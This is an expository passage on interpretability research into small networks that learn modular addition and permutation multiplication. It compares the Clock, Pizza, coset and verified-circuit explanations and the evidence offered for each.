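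To find out what a network uses, we have to change an internal value and watch the output, and it matters which value we change. If we force the first value to +1, the pairs and chain networks both output $x_3x_4$. If we force the second value to +1 instead, the pairs network outputs $x_1x_2$ and the chain network outputs $x_4$.

### Modular addition and its few frequencies

Modular addition is the best-studied case in trained networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 112 and give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay called grokking.

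If all 113 numbers are equally likely, the constant 1 and the waves $\sqrt2\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sqrt2\sin(w_ka)$ form an orthonormal basis for functions of one number. Here $w_k=2\pi k/113$, and the frequency $k$ runs from 1 to 56. The trained network relied on only five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network first converts each number into sines and cosines at these frequencies, which places the numbers around circles. It then combines the two inputs with trigonometric identities such as

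$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit of the form $\sum_k\alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. All five cosines equal 1 when $c$ is correct. For other candidates, the cosines take different values and partly cancel.

Five terms of this form explained 95% of the variance of the logits. Replacing the real logits with these terms lowered the loss from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

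Any network with the same logits would pass these tests, whatever mechanism produced the logits. Nanda and colleagues therefore also examined the weights and neurons, and they describe the periodic patterns on their own as only "suggestive evidence". For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Keeping only the ten directions that the output weights read at the key frequencies halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

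### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock because it adds angles as the hour hand of a clock does. They trained two transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Model A had constant attention, which mixes the two inputs in fixed proportions, and Model B had ordinary attention. Both models placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that Model A used a different method, which they named the Pizza.

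The Pizza averages the two points on the circle. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are their angles, the midpoint is

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\Big).$$

The line from the centre through this midpoint depends only on $a+b$, so it identifies the answer. The method fails when the two points are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A Pizza network has to combine several circles to handle such cases.

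For one frequency, the two methods give these logits:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\Big|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

Two fully trained networks, one of each kind, give the same answer to every sum. If we expand their answers, every coefficient matches. The logits do differ, but less than one might expect. Since

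$$\Big|\cos\frac x2\Big|=\frac2\pi+\frac4{3\pi}\cos x-\cdots,$$

the largest term in the Pizza's logit is the Clock formula itself, with 81% of the variance. Another 18% lies in the two terms $\cos(2\theta_a-\theta_c)$ and $\cos(2\theta_b-\theta_c)$. A complete spectrum of the logits would therefore distinguish the methods, but an analyst who kept only the largest term would describe both as Clocks.

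Zhong and colleagues made this comparison on Model A after restricting its embeddings to one circle at a time. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance of the logits, and the Pizza formula explained about 99%. They also used tests that don't require an expansion:

- **Gradients.** The Pizza adds the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect on a logit. The average similarity between the two gradients was 99% in Model A and 33% in Model B.
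- **Dependence on distance.** They compared the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same $a-b$ to its spread over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 in Model A, where the distance between the inputs mattered a great deal, and 0.85 in Model B.
- **Isolated circles.** With one circle, Model A answered only 32.8% of sums correctly, and it failed completely at certain values of $a-b$. With three circles it reached 91.4%. Model B reached 100% with three, and its accuracy did not depend on $a-b$.

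The gradient result follows partly from Model A's design, because constant attention forces the model to add the embeddings in fixed proportions. The isolation test is more informative because it changes the network. An engineer who believed Model A was a Clock and removed circles from it would have predicted the wrong pattern of errors.

The Clock formula also fit Model B imperfectly. With one circle isolated, the logits of the correct answers varied with $a+b$, which the formula does not predict, and Zhong and colleagues only conjecture why. They also found networks that arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles.

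### Attempts to unify the two methods

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock does not arise in ordinary training. In all the architectures they studied, the input to a first-layer neuron was close to

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi_L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi_R),$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons receive only the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the Pizza. These sums fill a disc. If the shifts are independent, the neurons receive both points separately, and the possible pairs of points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

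They downloaded trained networks released by Zhong and colleagues and grouped the neurons by frequency. In the supposed Clock network, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance of a group's inputs, and the points formed a disc, as in the Pizza network. Only a network that received the two embeddings side by side needed four components, each explaining about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

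This is strong evidence against the Clock account's claim that attention adds the angles before the neurons receive their input. If it did, a circle would appear rather than a disc. But two networks can both have a disc at this stage and process it differently afterwards, so the result does not by itself explain why the logits of Models A and B depended so differently on $a-b$.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) unifies the methods at a more abstract level by comparing them to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, the remainders of a number after division by 3 and 5 together determine its remainder after division by 15. The number 59 is prime, so it has no such factors, but a group of neurons with frequency 15 repeats about every $59/15\approx3.9$ steps. If it responds strongly to $a$, it also responds strongly to $a\pm4$.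 Each group thus narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several groups with different spacings single out one. Both Clock and Pizza networks fit this description, despite what the paper calls their "low level differences".

Whether the two networks count as having the same mechanism therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The abstract description is enough to explain why several frequencies are necessary, but we need the detailed one to predict which sums will fail after someone removes a circle.

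Everyone in this dispute accepts the periodicity. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies that found numbers arranged in circles. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found neurons tuned to single frequencies both in networks that grokked and in networks that learned steadily. The inverse participation ratio, usually defined as one over the effective number of coefficients, averaged 0.43 and 0.53, so a typical neuron used about two coefficients. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) kept or removed frequencies in networks trained with two different learning rules, with randomly chosen frequencies as a control. Both networks relied on a small set of frequencies, but one spread its reliance over more of them.

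### Multiplying permutations

Researchers had a similar dispute about multiplication of permutations, this time after training the same kind of network on the same task. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group called $S_5$, where the product $ab$ means applying $b$ first and then $a$.

Irreducible representations, or irreps, are the counterparts of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each permutation $a$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$, and it is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller representations. For addition modulo 113, most irreps are rotations, one for each frequency. $S_5$ has seven irreps, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The 120 entries of these matrices, suitably scaled, form an orthonormal basis for functions on the group when all permutations are equally likely.

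In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer on this task. They concluded that the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each candidate $c$ a logit equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $c=ab$.

Chughtai and colleagues' main network used only two irreps, the sign and the standard irrep. The sign is +1 for permutations produced by an even number of swaps and −1 for those produced by an odd number. The standard irrep has 4×4 matrices. The traces for these two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits. The standard irrep also accounted for 93% of the variance of the input embeddings, and the sign accounted for the rest. When they removed the hidden-layer directions that carried the standard $\rho(ab)$, the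 loss rose from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55. Removing the directions for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ did not change the loss.

This removal test can't establish that the network multiplies matrices. Each logit is a weighted sum of neurons, so if the logits depend on the entries of $\rho(ab)$, some weighted sums of neurons must supply those entries, whatever the individual neurons compute.

There is also a simple way to get the same logits without matrices. For the standard irrep,

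$$\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1})=(\text{number of positions where }ab\text{ and }c\text{ agree})-1.$$

A network could find this number by multiplying 4×4 matrices or by checking the five positions separately and counting the matches. Both methods compute the same function, so we can't determine which one a network uses from the coefficients of its logits.

### Cosets behind the same irreps

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found a mechanism closer to counting. A coset here is the set of all permutations that send one given position to another. The product $ab$ sends position 1 to position 5 exactly when $b$ sends 1 to the position that $a$ sends to 5. A neuron can check this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions, then subtracting the value of the position where $b$ sends 1 from the value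 of the position that $a$ sends to 5. The difference is 0 only if the two positions match, and any other result counts as evidence against the permutations that send 1 to 5. Because a rectified linear unit outputs 0 for negative inputs, the network needs a second neuron with the opposite signs to detect negative differences.

The coset account predicts the same concentration on irreps. A function that depends only on where a permutation sends 1 has five possible values, and all of its variance lies in the standard irrep. So finding 93% of an embedding's variance there doesn't show whether the embedding stores matrices or positions.

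Across 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, most of them by a factor of more than a million. Stander and colleagues then altered the $S_5$ networks to test the account:

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| swap the two embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | about 22.4 |
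| reverse both signs | 100% | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| replace rectified linear units with absolute values | 100% | $3.7\times10^{-13}$ |

The sign reversals don't separate the accounts, because matrix multiplication would give the same accuracies. Reversing the sign of $\rho(a)$ alone reverses the product and makes the right answer the least likely, and reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged. The absolute-value test separates the accounts better. Stander and colleagues expected perfect accuracy, because an absolute value is 0 only when the two inputs cancel, and they say the matrix account does not predict the improvement.

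They concede that the matrix method could solve the task and that most of the evidence for it fits both accounts. They could not reproduce the rest, in particular the evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except for the sign. They also say that the project was difficult even with advantages such as an orthonormal basis and access to every possible input.

### Checking explanations with proofs

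Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each earlier account was partly right. For the standard irrep, their circuit uses five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the matrices $\rho(a)$ merely permute. If $u$ and $v$ range over these vectors and $p$ is a fixed vector, the logit is

$$-\sum_{u,v}\big(u^\top\rho(c)\,v\big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[u^\top\rho(a)\,p-p^\top\rho(b)\,v\big],$$

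where ReLU is the rectified linear unit. There is one neuron for each of the 25 pairs $(u,v)$. Its input from $a$ is a combination of entries of $\rho(a)$, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. That input can take only five values, one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. Neither observation implies the other, and neither specifies how the neurons must fit together.

The formula also explains the absolute-value test. A rectified linear unit returns half of its input plus half of the input's absolute value. The five vectors add up to 0, so the half-input terms cancel in the sum over pairs, leaving only the absolute-value terms. Replacing the rectified linear units with absolute values therefore doubles every logit, which makes a confident network much more confident.

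It also explains a finding by Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learned the standard irrep more often than the other 4×4 irrep, which seemed equally simple. Wu and colleagues point out that the other irrep needs at least ten vectors, and so 100 neurons instead of 25.

To test an explanation, they turned it into a proof that the network is accurate. They used the explanation to construct an idealised network and calculated the margin by which its correct logit exceeds every other. Then they bounded how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin for an input exceeds that bound, the real network must be right on that input. Because of the circuit's symmetry, one run of the idealised network gives the margin for all 14,400 inputs.

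They applied this to 100 networks trained on $S_5$:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| test every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| coset account | 0% | – |
| circuit of permuted vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The guarantees from the third method were either close to 100% or close to 0%. In 55 of the networks, Wu and colleagues found no departure from their circuit, and the average guarantee was 91.7%. In the other 45, some pairs of vectors were missing or the vector $p$ varied from neuron to neuron, and the proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Yet all the networks they examined had neurons concentrated on single irreps and on cosets, so the internal coefficients looked equally convincing whether or not the explanation fitted the network.

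Interventions had also failed to reveal this. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method, and got results in the same direction as before. They conclude that such tests can refute an explanation but provide weaker evidence for one that passes.

Proofs have the opposite weakness. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one may only mean that someone was too pessimistic in turning the explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this may have happened to the coset account, which they still regard as a partial explanation. They claim to understand only about half of their networks.
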